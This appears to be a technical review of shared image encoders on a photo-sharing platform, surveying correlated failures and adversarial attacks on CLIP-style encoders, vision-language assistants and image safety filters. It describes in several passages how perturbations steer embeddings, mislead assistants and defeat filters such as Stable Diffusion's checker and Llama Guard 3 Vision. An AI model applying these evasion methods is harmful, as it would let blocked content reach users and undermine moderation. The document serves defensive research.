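*Picking on the Same Person* tested whether sharing makes the same people receive bad results from several systems. It measures this as

H = (share of people for whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates).

Independent failures would give H = 1. If two classifiers each fail on 5% of people and their failures are independent, both should fail on 0.25%. If both actually fail on the same 1% of people, H = 4. Dividing by the product of the failure rates makes accurate and inaccurate systems comparable.

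The image experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and tested whether classifiers could detect earrings in one task and necklaces in the other. The team built classifiers for both tasks in three ways, with five training runs for each. Linear probing fitted a simple classifier to the fixed features of a CLIP model with 150 million parameters. Fine-tuning also adjusted CLIP itself for each task. The third method trained a network with the same design from scratch on CelebA.

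Classifiers trained from scratch failed together more than those sharing CLIP, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training from scratch gave the highest H, followed by linear probing and then fine-tuning. The team tentatively suggests that the networks trained from scratch picked up peculiarities of CelebA, while CLIP's much larger training set kept the others from doing so.

This is good evidence that sharing a model doesn't always make failures more alike, but the comparison differs from the platform's choice. The networks trained from scratch used only CelebA, so they shared all their training data. The platform would be choosing between one pretrained encoder and several different ones, each trained on a huge collection from the web, and the experiment didn't test the option of using several. It also covered only two closely related tasks. The team had begun with four but dropped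 eyeglasses and neckties because the models made so few errors on them that nobody in the data was misclassified on all four.

The comparison between linear probing and fine-tuning is more useful because both start from CLIP. Linear probing, which corresponds to the platform's frozen encoder, gave the higher H. It again gave the highest H when the team adapted a language model, RoBERTa, to four text tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. The team also tried BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the original model's parameters unchanged, and its H was about the same as that of full fine-tuning. The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor guide to how often models fail together.

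On the platform, the form of sharing that uses the fewest resources may therefore also concentrate failures the most. Fine-tuning a copy of f for each component could reduce joint failures, but the engineers would have to run every copy on every photo, and a single index might no longer work for all of them. BitFit would reduce storage, because each component would keep only a small set of changed values, but the engineers would still have to run every copy.

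Sharing training data can have a similar effect even without a shared model. In other experiments, the team trained classifiers for different tasks either on the same people's records or on separate records from the same source. Using the same records generally raised H, though unevenly. Accuracy barely changed, so engineers who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

### Defending monoculture

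Hedden and Raghavan mainly argue against the objection that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every opportunity. They reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even with a shared algorithm, the second firm may well hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's choice is no longer available.

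Safety filters have no such limit, because they apply a threshold, and accepting one photo doesn't take a place from another. If a thousand sites use the same filter, they will all wrongly block the same harmless photos and let through the same forbidden ones. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their reply depends on scarcity. They give film awards as an example, since every jury can choose the same actor, and agree that strict monoculture there would probably exclude more people.

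Their discussion of gaming is the closest they come to considering an attacker. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it should measure. In a model they discuss, gaming one test raises the score on that test a lot and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises every score a little. A single test should therefore encourage gaming, but using many tests may not prevent it, because a candidate can still choose one firm and game its test.

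They suggest combining the tests into one average that every firm uses. Suppose gaming adds 10 points to one of five scores, while real improvement adds 3 points to each. Gaming raises the average by 2 points and improvement raises it by 3, so the candidate does better by improving. This is a monoculture, since all firms use the same final score, but that score draws on five different tests.

The argument assumes that job applicants have an honest alternative to gaming the tests, but an attacker often has none. Someone uploading a forbidden photo can't make it acceptable without defeating the purpose of the upload. The model also assumes that gaming one test leaves the others unchanged, but a perturbation that fools one encoder may also fool others. An attacker with copies of all five encoders can also search directly for a perturbation that raises their average score. Averaging might still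 make that search harder, but we can't infer how much harder from the incentives of job applicants.

The case for combining is stronger for ordinary errors. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, where each firm's estimate of a candidate had random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared a single shared estimate, a separate estimate for each firm, and a shared average of the separate estimates. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the shared average. They did almost as well with separate estimates, and worst with the single shared estimate.

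The average did well because independent errors partly cancel. If k estimates each have error σ and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With σ = 0.5 and five estimates, the error falls to 0.22 if the estimates are independent, but only to 0.39 if their correlation is 0.5. The simulations assumed independence, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible because people and algorithms often make the same mistakes.

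Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a monoculture may be that it explores too little. If everyone follows the same record of past results, a good option that has a few unlucky early results may never get another chance. In their simulations, separate groups that didn't share results identified the better of two options more often. The same could happen with encoders. If every firm adopts the current favourite, nobody learns how well the alternatives hold up in use. But they note that a little experimentation or variety among users can be enough to avoid the problem.

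They are unsure whether combining algorithms is practical in hiring, where it might require asking every manager for an opinion on every candidate. Combining encoders is easier. The platform's engineers could run k public encoders on each photo and give all five components the joined result,

F(x) = (f_1(x), f_2(x), …, f_k(x)).

The components would still share one index and tend to agree with each other, but the engineers would have to audit k encoders, run all of them on every upload and store k vectors per photo. They would give up most of the savings in running cost in exchange for better accuracy on ordinary photos and perhaps some protection against an attacker.

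## Does one perturbation mislead every component?

The derivation shows that an altered photo fools every component that receives only its embedding, if that embedding is close enough to the attacker's target. Only experiments can show how close attackers can get, and what happens to components that read patch features or run a retrained copy of the encoder.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early attack, *AdvCLIP* (2023), used a generative network to produce universal perturbations for CLIP. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Most later attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, and researchers have tried them on components ranging from search engines to visual assistants.

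### Steering an embedding to a chosen target

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the full weights of ImageBind or AudioCLIP but no access to the components. They drew 100 random examples from each of several standard datasets and paired every input with a randomly chosen target from another modality, such as a photo of one object with the text label of a different object. The attacker then changed each input in up to 7,500 small steps, each meant to raise the cosine similarity between the input's embedding and the target's.

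In ImageBind, unaltered photos had an average similarity of 0.29 to their own labels and 0.09 to their random targets. With a budget of 16/255, the attack raised the similarity to the target to 0.96, more than three times the similarity between an unaltered photo and its own label. Even a budget of 1/255 raised it to 0.57 and gave 93% of the photos the attacker's label.

The table gives the results for all the components they built on ImageBind. The budget for sound applies to spectrogram values, so it can't be compared with the pixel budgets.

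| Component | Budget | Correct on unaltered inputs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classification | 16/255 | 67% | 100% |
| Sound classification | 0.05 | 23% | 100% |
| Finding the caption for a sound | 0.05 | 13% | 99% |
| Thermal image classification | 8/255 | 68% | 100% |
| Image generation | 16/255 | 42% | 64% |
| Text generation | 16/255 | (no unsafe descriptions) | 64% or 68% |

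ImageBind gave altered photos the attacker's label more reliably than it gave real photos the correct one. AudioCLIP did too, labeling 100% of altered photos as the attacker intended but only 27% of real photos correctly. The sound results show that the attack also exploits the connection between sounds and text, which ImageBind learned only indirectly.

The thermal result is less impressive than it looks because the classifier had only two labels, "person" and "street", so the attacker just had to turn one into the other. A budget of 1/255 raised the share of images given the wrong label only from 32% to 39%.

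To test image generation, Zhang and colleagues passed the embeddings to a generator called BindDiffusion and had a separate classifier label the pictures it produced. The attacker's label came first for 64% of the pictures and was among the top five for 92%. The generator was unreliable even without an attack, and they expect the attack to be more effective with better generators. They also ran the separate classifier, which does not depend on ImageBind, directly on the altered photos. It still gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the attack, and never gave the attacker's label.

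The text test used PandaGPT as the assistant and one target for every image, "A criminal with a gun". GPT-4o judged whether PandaGPT's description contained anything unsafe. The article reports a success rate of 64% in its text but 68% in its table. The criterion was looser than the one for pictures, because any unsafe content counted as a success.

### Why a generator needs a closer match

In another experiment, the attacker couldn't see ImageBind's weights and could only submit images and receive their embeddings. Zhang and colleagues first stopped each run once the image was close enough to its target to fool the classifier, which took about 19,000 queries on average. The similarity to the target had reached only 0.26, but the attack fooled the classifier on 98% of photos. The image generator didn't produce the target from any of them.

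When every run continued to 100,000 queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the share of altered photos that fooled the generator rose to 38%, while the share that fooled the classifier stayed at 98%. Both components received the same photos, so between 36% and 38% of them must have fooled both. This is one of the few results that show how often a single input misleads two different components.

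The geometry suggests a reason for the gap. Suppose t is the target's embedding, c is its similarity to the altered photo's embedding, and both embeddings have length 1. Then

f(x′) = c · t + √(1 − c²) · r,

where r is a vector of length 1 at right angles to t. At c = 0.26, the part along t has length 0.26 and the rest has length 0.97. A classifier only compares c with the photo's similarity to the other labels. Since the similarity to an unrelated label is typically about 0.09, 0.26 is usually enough to win. A generator uses the whole vector, most of which has nothing to do with the target. At c = 0.96, the unrelated part shrinks to 0.28.

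Real photos have a similarity of only 0.29 to their labels, but the generator can still draw a recognisable picture from many of them. The rest of a real photo's vector probably describes details of the same scene that the label doesn't mention, such as the colour of a dog or the grass behind it. A weak attack doesn't provide consistent details like these.

The earlier bound is cautious, since it guarantees very little at the measured similarity, yet the attack succeeded on every photo. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a distance η of 0.28, so the bound allows the target's lead over the next label to shrink by as much as 0.57.

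### Attacking the patch features

Moving the summary vector may not be enough to mislead components that use patch vectors. In their untargeted attack, Hu and colleagues adjusted the pixels over 250 steps to reduce the cosine similarity between each patch's clean and altered vectors in every main layer of a public CLIP encoder. They also randomly resized the image during these steps so that the perturbation would work at different resolutions.

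The researchers made one set of altered images using a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and another using a CLIP convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L. They tested both sets on eleven segmentation models, six object detectors, three captioning models and two models that answer questions about images. The table shows two of the segmentation models, one captioning model and averages for the other tasks. Segmentation models label every pixel, and their score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures similarity to captions that people wrote.

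| Task | Clean | Attack made on ViT-B/16 | Attack made on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, SAN (uses ViT-B) | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| Segmentation, FC-CLIP (uses ConvNeXt-L) | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detection, known classes | 100% | 37% | 29% |
| Detection, new classes | 100% | 20% | 14% |
| Captioning, LLaVA | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| Question answering | 100% | 67% | 88% |

Hu and colleagues highlight that the detectors fell to 29% and 14% of their clean performance and question answering fell to 67%, but these figures come from different perturbations. Both perturbations made every component worse. However, the images that most damaged the detectors left question answering almost intact, and the images that most damaged question answering did less damage to the detectors than the first set did.

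The detectors lost more performance on new classes because they had learned the 48 known classes from labelled examples but relied on CLIP's language pretraining to recognise the 17 new ones. Components that depend more on the encoder's pretraining lose more performance when an attacker disrupts the encoder.

Another test shows why the attack covers so many layers. On a second dataset, the segmentation model CAT-Seg scored 46.2 on clean images and 4.2 under the full attack. It scored 22.2 when Hu and colleagues attacked only the summary vector in each layer, and 11.2 when they attacked every vector in the last layer alone. They point out that some models take features only from particular layers of the encoder, so an attacker can't know in advance which layers matter.

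*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested DINOv2, an encoder from Meta that learns from images without captions. DINOv2 isn't a joint space, but developers share it among components in the same way. The researchers froze it, trained a classifier and a segmentation model on its output, and then made perturbations with a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels per pixel.

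| Attack on the small DINOv2 model | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the encoder's patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On the classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation model | 40.6 | 9.2 |

An attack designed without knowledge of either component damaged each almost as much as an attack designed for that component, but the attack designed for the segmentation model left the classifier with much of its accuracy. An encoder can therefore be a single point of failure even if perturbations designed for one component transfer poorly to the others. Attacking without knowledge of the component also cut the average precision of image search on easy queries from 82.1 to 0.6. The largest version of DINOv2 did slightly better, with precision falling from 85.2 to 7.4.

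An attacker can also choose which part of the encoder's computation to disrupt. In a vision transformer, attention determines how much each patch's vector draws on the other patches. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compares attacks on attention, on the final embedding, and on both together. Attacking attention did more damage than attacking the embedding to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are in the image. The reverse was true for classification and search, which depend on the image's overall content.

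The difference between the attention and embedding attacks was small for some tasks. Segmentation scores fell from 0.42 to 0.008 under the attention attack and to 0.026 under the embedding attack, both too low to be usable. The difference mattered more for captioning, where the score fell from 1.29 to 0.08 under one attack and 0.19 under the other. Depth estimation was harder to disrupt without knowing the task. The combined attack raised the average error from 0.49 to 1.46, while an attack designed for depth estimation raised it to 2.60. The segmentation and depth models used DINOv2, and the search and zero-shot tests used CLIP, so these results don't show that one altered image can defeat all the tasks.

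### Why assistants can still answer some questions

Question answering resisted Hu and colleagues' attack better than any other task. They suggest this is because assistants learn shortcuts from language. If someone asks what colour the banana in a photo is, an assistant may say "yellow" without relying on the photo.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *VEAttack*. They attacked the same public CLIP encoder that their target assistants used, which were OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The attack turns the encoder's patch vectors away from their correct directions without using the language model, the question or the right answer.

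They also supply part of what was missing from the earlier derivation, which gave no minimum effect for an untargeted attack. Suppose an assistant passes each patch vector to its language model through a linear layer with matrix W. If the attack changes a vector by Δ, then

‖WΔ‖ ≥ s · ‖Δ‖,

where s is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector. As long as s is greater than zero, the layer can't remove the disturbance. The proof stops at the language model's input, however, so the model could still give the right answer by relying on the question.

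The next table shows how much of their clean scores assistants kept under attack in three studies. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the SigLIP encoder inside Google's PaliGemma assistant.

| Assistant and attack | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, attack made on a different CLIP encoder, 8/255 (Hu and colleagues) | 53% | 70% |
| Average of three assistants, attack made on their own CLIP encoder, 4/255 (Mei and colleagues) | 6% | 55% on general questions, 24% on questions about text in the image |
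| PaliGemma, attack made on its own SigLIP encoder (Pulfer and colleagues) | 12% | 79% on yes-or-no questions, 53% on number questions, 54% on others |

The attack on the assistants' own encoder almost eliminated useful captions at half of Hu and colleagues' budget. Answers survived better than captions in every case, but by a much smaller margin when the question was about text in the image. This supports the explanation that assistants rely on language, since an assistant can often guess the colour of a banana but not what a shop sign says.

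Mei and colleagues also measured attention inside the language model. Average attention to the user's instructions was 0.47 when the model answered questions and 0.35 when it wrote captions. Average attention to the image was 0.08 for questions and 0.10 for captions. This fits the same explanation, but the difference for the image is small, and attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

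Guessing may account for much of the apparent resistance on yes-or-no questions. PaliGemma's accuracy on them fell from 95.9% to 76.0%. If blind guessing gets half of them right, its margin above chance fell from 45.9 points to 26.0. It kept about 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is close to the figures for the other questions. An assistant that still answers most questions correctly may be getting much less from the image than its score suggests.

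To mislead the whole photo-sharing platform, an attacker has to disrupt both the summary vector, which search uses, and the patch vectors, which the assistant uses. Mei and colleagues found that attacking both wasn't ideal at either perturbation budget. With a budget of 4/255, the smaller LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 when they attacked only the summary vector, to 10.5 when they attacked both, and to 7.1 when they attacked only the patch vectors. Attacking both therefore weakens the effect on the assistant only slightly.

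### When a component has its own copy of the encoder

The results are much less consistent when developers have trained a component's encoder further. Liu and colleagues studied DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP. A standard attack on the original CLIP, with a budget of 8/255, reduced how often CLIP found the right caption from 46.2% to 0.1%. The same attacked images lowered DenseCLIP's score only from 24.0 to 20.3. An attack on DenseCLIP reduced its score to zero, but CLIP still found the right caption 42.1% of the time.

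Attacking both models at once didn't solve the attacker's problem, because changes that hurt the detector often conflicted with changes that hurt CLIP, and the detector's influence dominated. Liu and colleagues therefore designed MT-AdvCLIP, which first uses a perturbation budget of 6/255 against the detector and then 2/255 against CLIP. It reduced the detector's score to 5.1 and CLIP's caption search score to 0.24%. For the same setting, they report a 78.8% reduction in the detector's score in one table and 89.8% in another. Their overall average reduction of 89.15% is consistent with the 78.8% figure.

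MT-AdvCLIP shows that one perturbation can mislead both an encoder and a model fine-tuned from it, but the attacker needs the weights of both. This is a much weaker threat than an attack that needs only the shared encoder. If a platform keeps its fine-tuned detector private, the attacker lacks one of the two sets of weights the method requires.

Pulfer and colleagues tested how the amount of further training affects an attack's success. They attacked the public version of DINOv2 and measured the accuracy of classifiers built on three versions of it. Accuracy was 0.2% with the encoder unchanged, 10.4% with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them, and 92.4% with full fine-tuning. Two other encoders, MAE and MSN, gave similar results, with 87.3% and 84.5% after full fine-tuning. Developers who use LoRA to save memory therefore get almost none of the protection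 that full fine-tuning provides.

We can't yet rely on full fine-tuning, because Hu and colleagues damaged a wide range of CLIP-based models without access to any of them. Their study compares the targets by encoder architecture rather than by how much further training each encoder had, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But their other results suggest that the strength of the attack explains some of the difference. Against a version of CAT-Seg with a larger encoder, their attack reduced the score from 50.4 to 22.4 with random resizing and only to 35.0 without it. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations don't survive resizing or flipping.

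Hu and colleagues also made perturbations on a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. These reduced FC-CLIP's score from 63.2 to 1.6, almost as far as perturbations from the original encoder, which reduced it to 0.6. In that case, fine-tuning did little to stop perturbations from transferring from one encoder to the other. Pulfer and colleagues tested fine-tuning only against their own attack and one designed for classification, so it is unclear how well a fully fine-tuned encoder would resist the stronger method.

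This uncertainty affects the more realistic version of the platform, where search uses a frozen SigLIP 2 and the assistant, Qwen3-VL, uses a further-trained copy. An attack on the public encoder would very likely disrupt search, but we can't tell from the experiments above how much it would affect the assistant.

### What an attacker could expect on a real platform

The evidence that one perturbation misleads every component is strongest for components that read the same embedding from a frozen encoder. An attacker who has the platform's encoder could probably make the classifier and the search index treat almost any photo as the chosen target, and make the image generator do so more than half the time.

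The evidence shows that components that read patch vectors fail, but not that an attacker can choose how they fail. The attacks on segmentation, detection and LLaVA-type assistants were all untargeted. An altered beach photo might appear in searches for "wedding cake" while the assistant describes something else. Hu and colleagues found cases where most models made the same mistake, such as detecting a person who wasn't there. They note that "person" is the most common class in the detectors' training data, so at least some of this agreement may come from the data rather than the encoder.

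Success rates for separate components also put only loose limits on how often one photo fools all of them. If an attack succeeds against each of five components on 90% of photos, it could fool all five on anywhere from 50% to 90% of photos. The studies mostly report results for one component at a time, and none tests a complete product.

Ordinary processing could also weaken the attack. The attackers in these experiments usually had the exact encoder and supplied digital files, whereas photo-sharing platforms typically compress uploads. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success of their attack on photo classification from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and 27% for AudioCLIP. When they designed the perturbation to account for compression, success recovered to 88% and 94%, respectively.

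That recovery may not extend to every component. After compression, the new images had a similarity of only 0.40 to their targets in ImageBind. At a similar level, 0.37, the image generator had produced the target 38% of the time. A photo designed to survive the upload might therefore still fool the classifier and the search index but often fail to fool the generator.

Commercial systems have had even less testing. Zhang and colleagues attacked Amazon's Titan embedding, but measured only the effect on zero-shot classification. The assistants in these studies are research or open models with CLIP or SigLIP encoders, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The tests don't include SigLIP 2 or assistants that have no encoder.

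## Should a safety filter share the encoder of the system it guards?

A wrong tag on the photo-sharing platform is a nuisance, but a safety filter that misclassifies a photo may let through the content it is meant to block. Whether the filter should run on the platform's common encoder f depends on whether it protects a human viewer, who sees the photo itself, or an assistant, which receives only its encoder's output.

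### What image filters are built on

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with an early filter that works entirely on embeddings. As Boykis (2022) describes it, the program embeds each new picture with CLIP and shows the user a black box instead if the embedding is too similar to any of 17 stored vectors. It blocks a picture x when

cos(f(x), c_i) > θ_i for at least one i,

where c_i is the embedding of an unwanted concept and θ_i is the threshold for that concept. Comments in a version of the code on Hex, a software library site, explain that the c_i come from CLIP's text encoder and that the developers set the thresholds by hand. The code on Hugging Face also stores three "special care" embeddings, and it takes only the summary vector from the image encoder.

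The developers hid the list of concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to the model card that DeepInfra reproduces. But CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names the public CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent model, so the encoder was not hidden. The first version of Stable Diffusion used the same CLIP model's text encoder to interpret prompts, according to the project description on GitLink. The generator and its filter therefore used two halves of one joint space.

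Other developers kept the encoder and replaced the list of concepts with a trained classifier. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a filter for sexual imagery in which a small model turns features from a frozen CLIP image encoder into a safety score. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five popular image filters, four of which use CLIP.

Newer filters are complete vision-language models. Google made the filter in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 assistant. Given an image and a written policy, it estimates the probability that the image violates the policy. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models share one frozen SigLIP encoder "for simplicity". A company that guards one of these assistants with ShieldGemma 2 would run both on the same encoder, unless the fine-tuning changed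 the filter's copy. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that the Llama Guard 4 filter has the same vision encoder as the Llama 4 Scout and Maverick assistants. A filter and an assistant from the same model family may therefore share an encoder by default.

### Filters that protect people

When the filter protects human viewers, sharing f removes the chance that a later component will catch what the filter missed. Suppose f maps a violent photo close to photos of beaches. The filter passes it, the classifier tags it "beach", and the search engine shows it to people looking for holiday pictures, who still see the violence because their vision doesn't depend on f.

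OpenAI reported that its final DALL·E 3 filter caught 93.9% of the sexual images in one test set and missed 6.1%. Suppose a platform adds a second check with the same miss rate, such as a tag that keeps explicit photos out of search results. Of 10,000 explicit photos, about 37 would pass both checks if their errors were independent, but 610 would pass if both checks missed the same photos.

A separate encoder only gives other components a chance to identify the photo correctly, and someone still has to act on the result. A search engine with its own encoder might recognise the photo as violent and return it to everyone who searches for violence. The photo would no longer appear in searches for beaches, but it would still be on the platform.

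### False alarms

Sharing an encoder also spreads false positives. If f places a harmless photo near a forbidden concept, the filter blocks the photo, and the classifier may give it an offensive tag. If the uploader appeals and the platform rechecks the photo with another model built on f, that model will probably repeat the error. A classifier with a different encoder might instead tag the photo "sunset" and give a human reviewer a reason to doubt the filter.

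False alarms are common even without an attacker. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) excluded Stable Diffusion's filter from its evaluation because it raised too many false alarms, although the paper considered the filter suitable for warning users. On one test set, the final DALL·E 3 filter caught 88.1% of sexual images but also flagged 10.4% of harmless ones. If one upload in a thousand were forbidden, a filter with those rates would catch 881 forbidden images in a million uploads and block about 104,000 harmless ones.

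More capable models aren't necessarily better filters. Qu and colleagues found that, when checking for hateful images, OpenAI's GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, while Q16, a CLIP-based filter, wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. On part of the UnsafeBench test set, which Google's team relabelled to match its own policies, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless images as violent and 11.3% as dangerous.

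Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, write that making a filter reject safe conversations "does not seem to be a useful goal" for an attacker. That is reasonable for a private conversation with an assistant, where attackers would only block their own requests. But on a public platform, someone might well want the filter to block a rival's campaign picture.

### Filters that protect an assistant

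However, a filter that reads the same embedding has an advantage when it guards the visual assistant, because the danger then lies in how the assistant interprets the image. In Zhang and colleagues' test of PandaGPT, an altered beach photo made the assistant describe an armed criminal. If such a filter would block the attacker's target by a clear margin, the distance bound implies that it would also block the altered photo.

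A filter with its own encoder may detect only the original beach in an altered photo and approve it. Zhang and colleagues' independent classifier never gave an altered photo the attacker's label. That independence would be valuable in a filter for human viewers, but in front of an assistant built on ImageBind, the same classifier would probably approve photos that the assistant interprets as something else. Network security has long had a similar problem. A monitor may interpret traffic differently from the machine it protects, and so approve something other than what the machine receives.

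Sharing weights isn't enough to prevent such mismatches, because software prepares an image before the encoder receives it. Gemma 3's encoder accepts only square images of 896 × 896 pixels, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* notes that resizing can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. An optional step cuts the image into several crops and enlarges each one. If this step is on for the assistant but off for the filter, the assistant might read a sign that the filter can't. Meta tells developers to send images to Llama Guard 4 at the same resolution and aspect ratio as they send them to the assistant. The instruction doesn't mention attacks, but following it also keeps the two models' readings of an image close.

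The filter and the assistant can also stop matching when developers replace one of them. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 as a replacement for its predecessor in systems with Llama 3 assistants, but documents a shared vision encoder only with Llama 4. An encoder-free assistant such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder to share, so a filter could closely match how it interprets inputs only if developers built the filter from the same language model.

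Even a perfect match helps only when the filter would block the false reading. If f makes a warning sign look like an advertisement, the filter and the assistant will both process it as an advertisement, and the assistant will give the user bad advice.

### One encoder can give two readings

A filter like Stable Diffusion's and a visual assistant can disagree even if they run the same encoder on identical pixels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* reports that Gemma 3's encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors per image. A filter like Stable Diffusion's reads one summary vector computed from the patch vectors. Since the summary compresses thousands of vectors into one, two images can have nearly the same summary and quite different patch vectors. The filter would then treat the images alike, although the assistant might describe them differently.

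The DALL·E 3 filter shows how easily a classifier can overlook small details. OpenAI tested it on 64 forbidden images, many with only a small offensive region. The table gives the number caught at several stages of development, calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Version of the filter | Caught out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 |
| After tuning and cleaning the training labels | 31 |
| After also training on images with small pasted-in regions | 41 |
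| After also checking three crops of each image | 50 |

The CLIP encoder stayed frozen, so the improvement from 1 to 41 images caught came entirely from better training of the small model behind it. The encoder's features must have contained information about the small regions, which the baseline failed to use. With three crops, the filter caught nine more images, partly because it had previously examined only the centre of pictures that weren't square, but fourteen still got through.

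Filters built from complete assistants narrow the gap because they also use patch features, but some gap remains because fine-tuning teaches the filter's language model to attend to different things.

Google's and Meta's instructions for their safety filters suggest that the photo-sharing platform needs two filters. Google designed ShieldGemma 2 to classify single images, not conversations, while Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to judge an image together with the user's text, not images alone. The platform could therefore screen uploads with a filter whose encoder differs from the one used for search and tagging, and guard the assistant with a filter that matches the assistant's encoder and image preparation.

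### How well filters withstand perturbations

Qu and colleagues also measured how filters perform under attack. For each of seven open filters, they sampled 500 images that the filter had classified correctly and perturbed them with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The table shows the percentage of real-world images that each filter still classified correctly. The many-step attack, projected gradient descent, refines the perturbation in up to 100 steps.

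| Filter | Built on | Random noise | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | CLIP | 100 | 49.7 | 0.2 |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 100 | 70.7 | 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | CLIP | 100 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP | 99.9 | 60.3 | 0.1 |
| NudeNet | Xception, trained from scratch | 100 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 94.5 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Vision-language model | 99.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 |

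Qu and colleagues conclude that filters built on large pretrained models are more robust than small ones trained from scratch. They base this on an average over four tests, one of which uses random noise. CLIP-based filters resist the one-step attack better than NudeNet, but the many-step attack succeeds on almost every image against all five conventional filters, so pretraining alone gives them no useful protection against a competent attacker.

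The scores for LLaVA and InstructBLIP are harder to interpret. LLaVA also uses a CLIP encoder, and Mei and colleagues showed that an attack on that encoder can badly disrupt LLaVA. Its score of 71.2% may therefore partly reflect the choice of attack, which had to make the model write the opposite verdict. Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA as a filter, and it kept 92.6% of its correct answers on their test images under the many-step attack. They trained it on ordinary labelled images, not perturbed ones, so this score may not hold against an attack on the encoder.

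Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision with 100 harmful conversations that included an image. Their attacker had the filter's full weights and altered only the image. The table shows how often the filter classified harmful content as safe.

| What the filter judged | No attack | 8/255 | No limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt and image | 21% | 70% | 82% |
| The assistant's answer, with the prompt and image as context | 6% | 22% | 27% |

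At 8/255, the filter still caught about 38% of the harmful prompts and 83% of the harmful answers it had caught before the attack. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the filter's reliance on the answer's text. The attack targeted only the filter, so the test doesn't measure how often one image would mislead both a Llama assistant and its filter.

Google's scores for ShieldGemma 2 don't measure how well it resists hidden changes to pixels. On Google's own test set, it caught about 90% of images in each of three categories, but those images had not been perturbed. The "adversarial" images in its training data are borderline pictures designed to confuse an earlier filter, not pictures with hidden pixel changes.

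Checking answers also reduces the problem of matching encoders, because the answer reflects whatever the assistant took from the image. Chi and colleagues advise developers to check both prompts and answers and to supplement image-based filters with text-only ones. A text-only filter has no image encoder to fool, so a perturbed photo can affect it only through the words the assistant writes. Such a filter can't protect people who view the photo directly, so the platform would still need an image filter for uploads.

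## Do different encoders fail independently?

A second encoder protects the platform only if it correctly reads some of the photos that f misreads. If both misread the same photos, the engineers pay for a second encoder that adds no protection. Decades ago, engineers working with duplicated computers and programs found that parts built separately can still fail together.

### Spare copies and different designs

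In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) criticise the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They distinguish redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a backup generator. It protects cheaply against random faults but does little against an attack that can reach every copy. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because the software on the next machine was so predictable. Diversity, which means using more than one kind of computer or operating system, limits how far such an attack can spread.

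If the platform's engineers run f on ten servers, search keeps working when one server breaks down, but all ten give an altered photo the same wrong embedding. Only a different encoder could embed the photo correctly.

Bruce Schneier co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* and later defended the single, expertly managed operating system. The two positions are compatible because uniformity can reduce the number of mistakes, while diversity limits the damage from each one.

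Diversity limits how many machines a single attack can reach. This holds even if attackers go after whatever is popular and would follow users to any alternative, as a commentator in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* argued.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers deliberately sought diversity through N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the Swedish railways around Gothenburg turned signals red when two programs disagreed.

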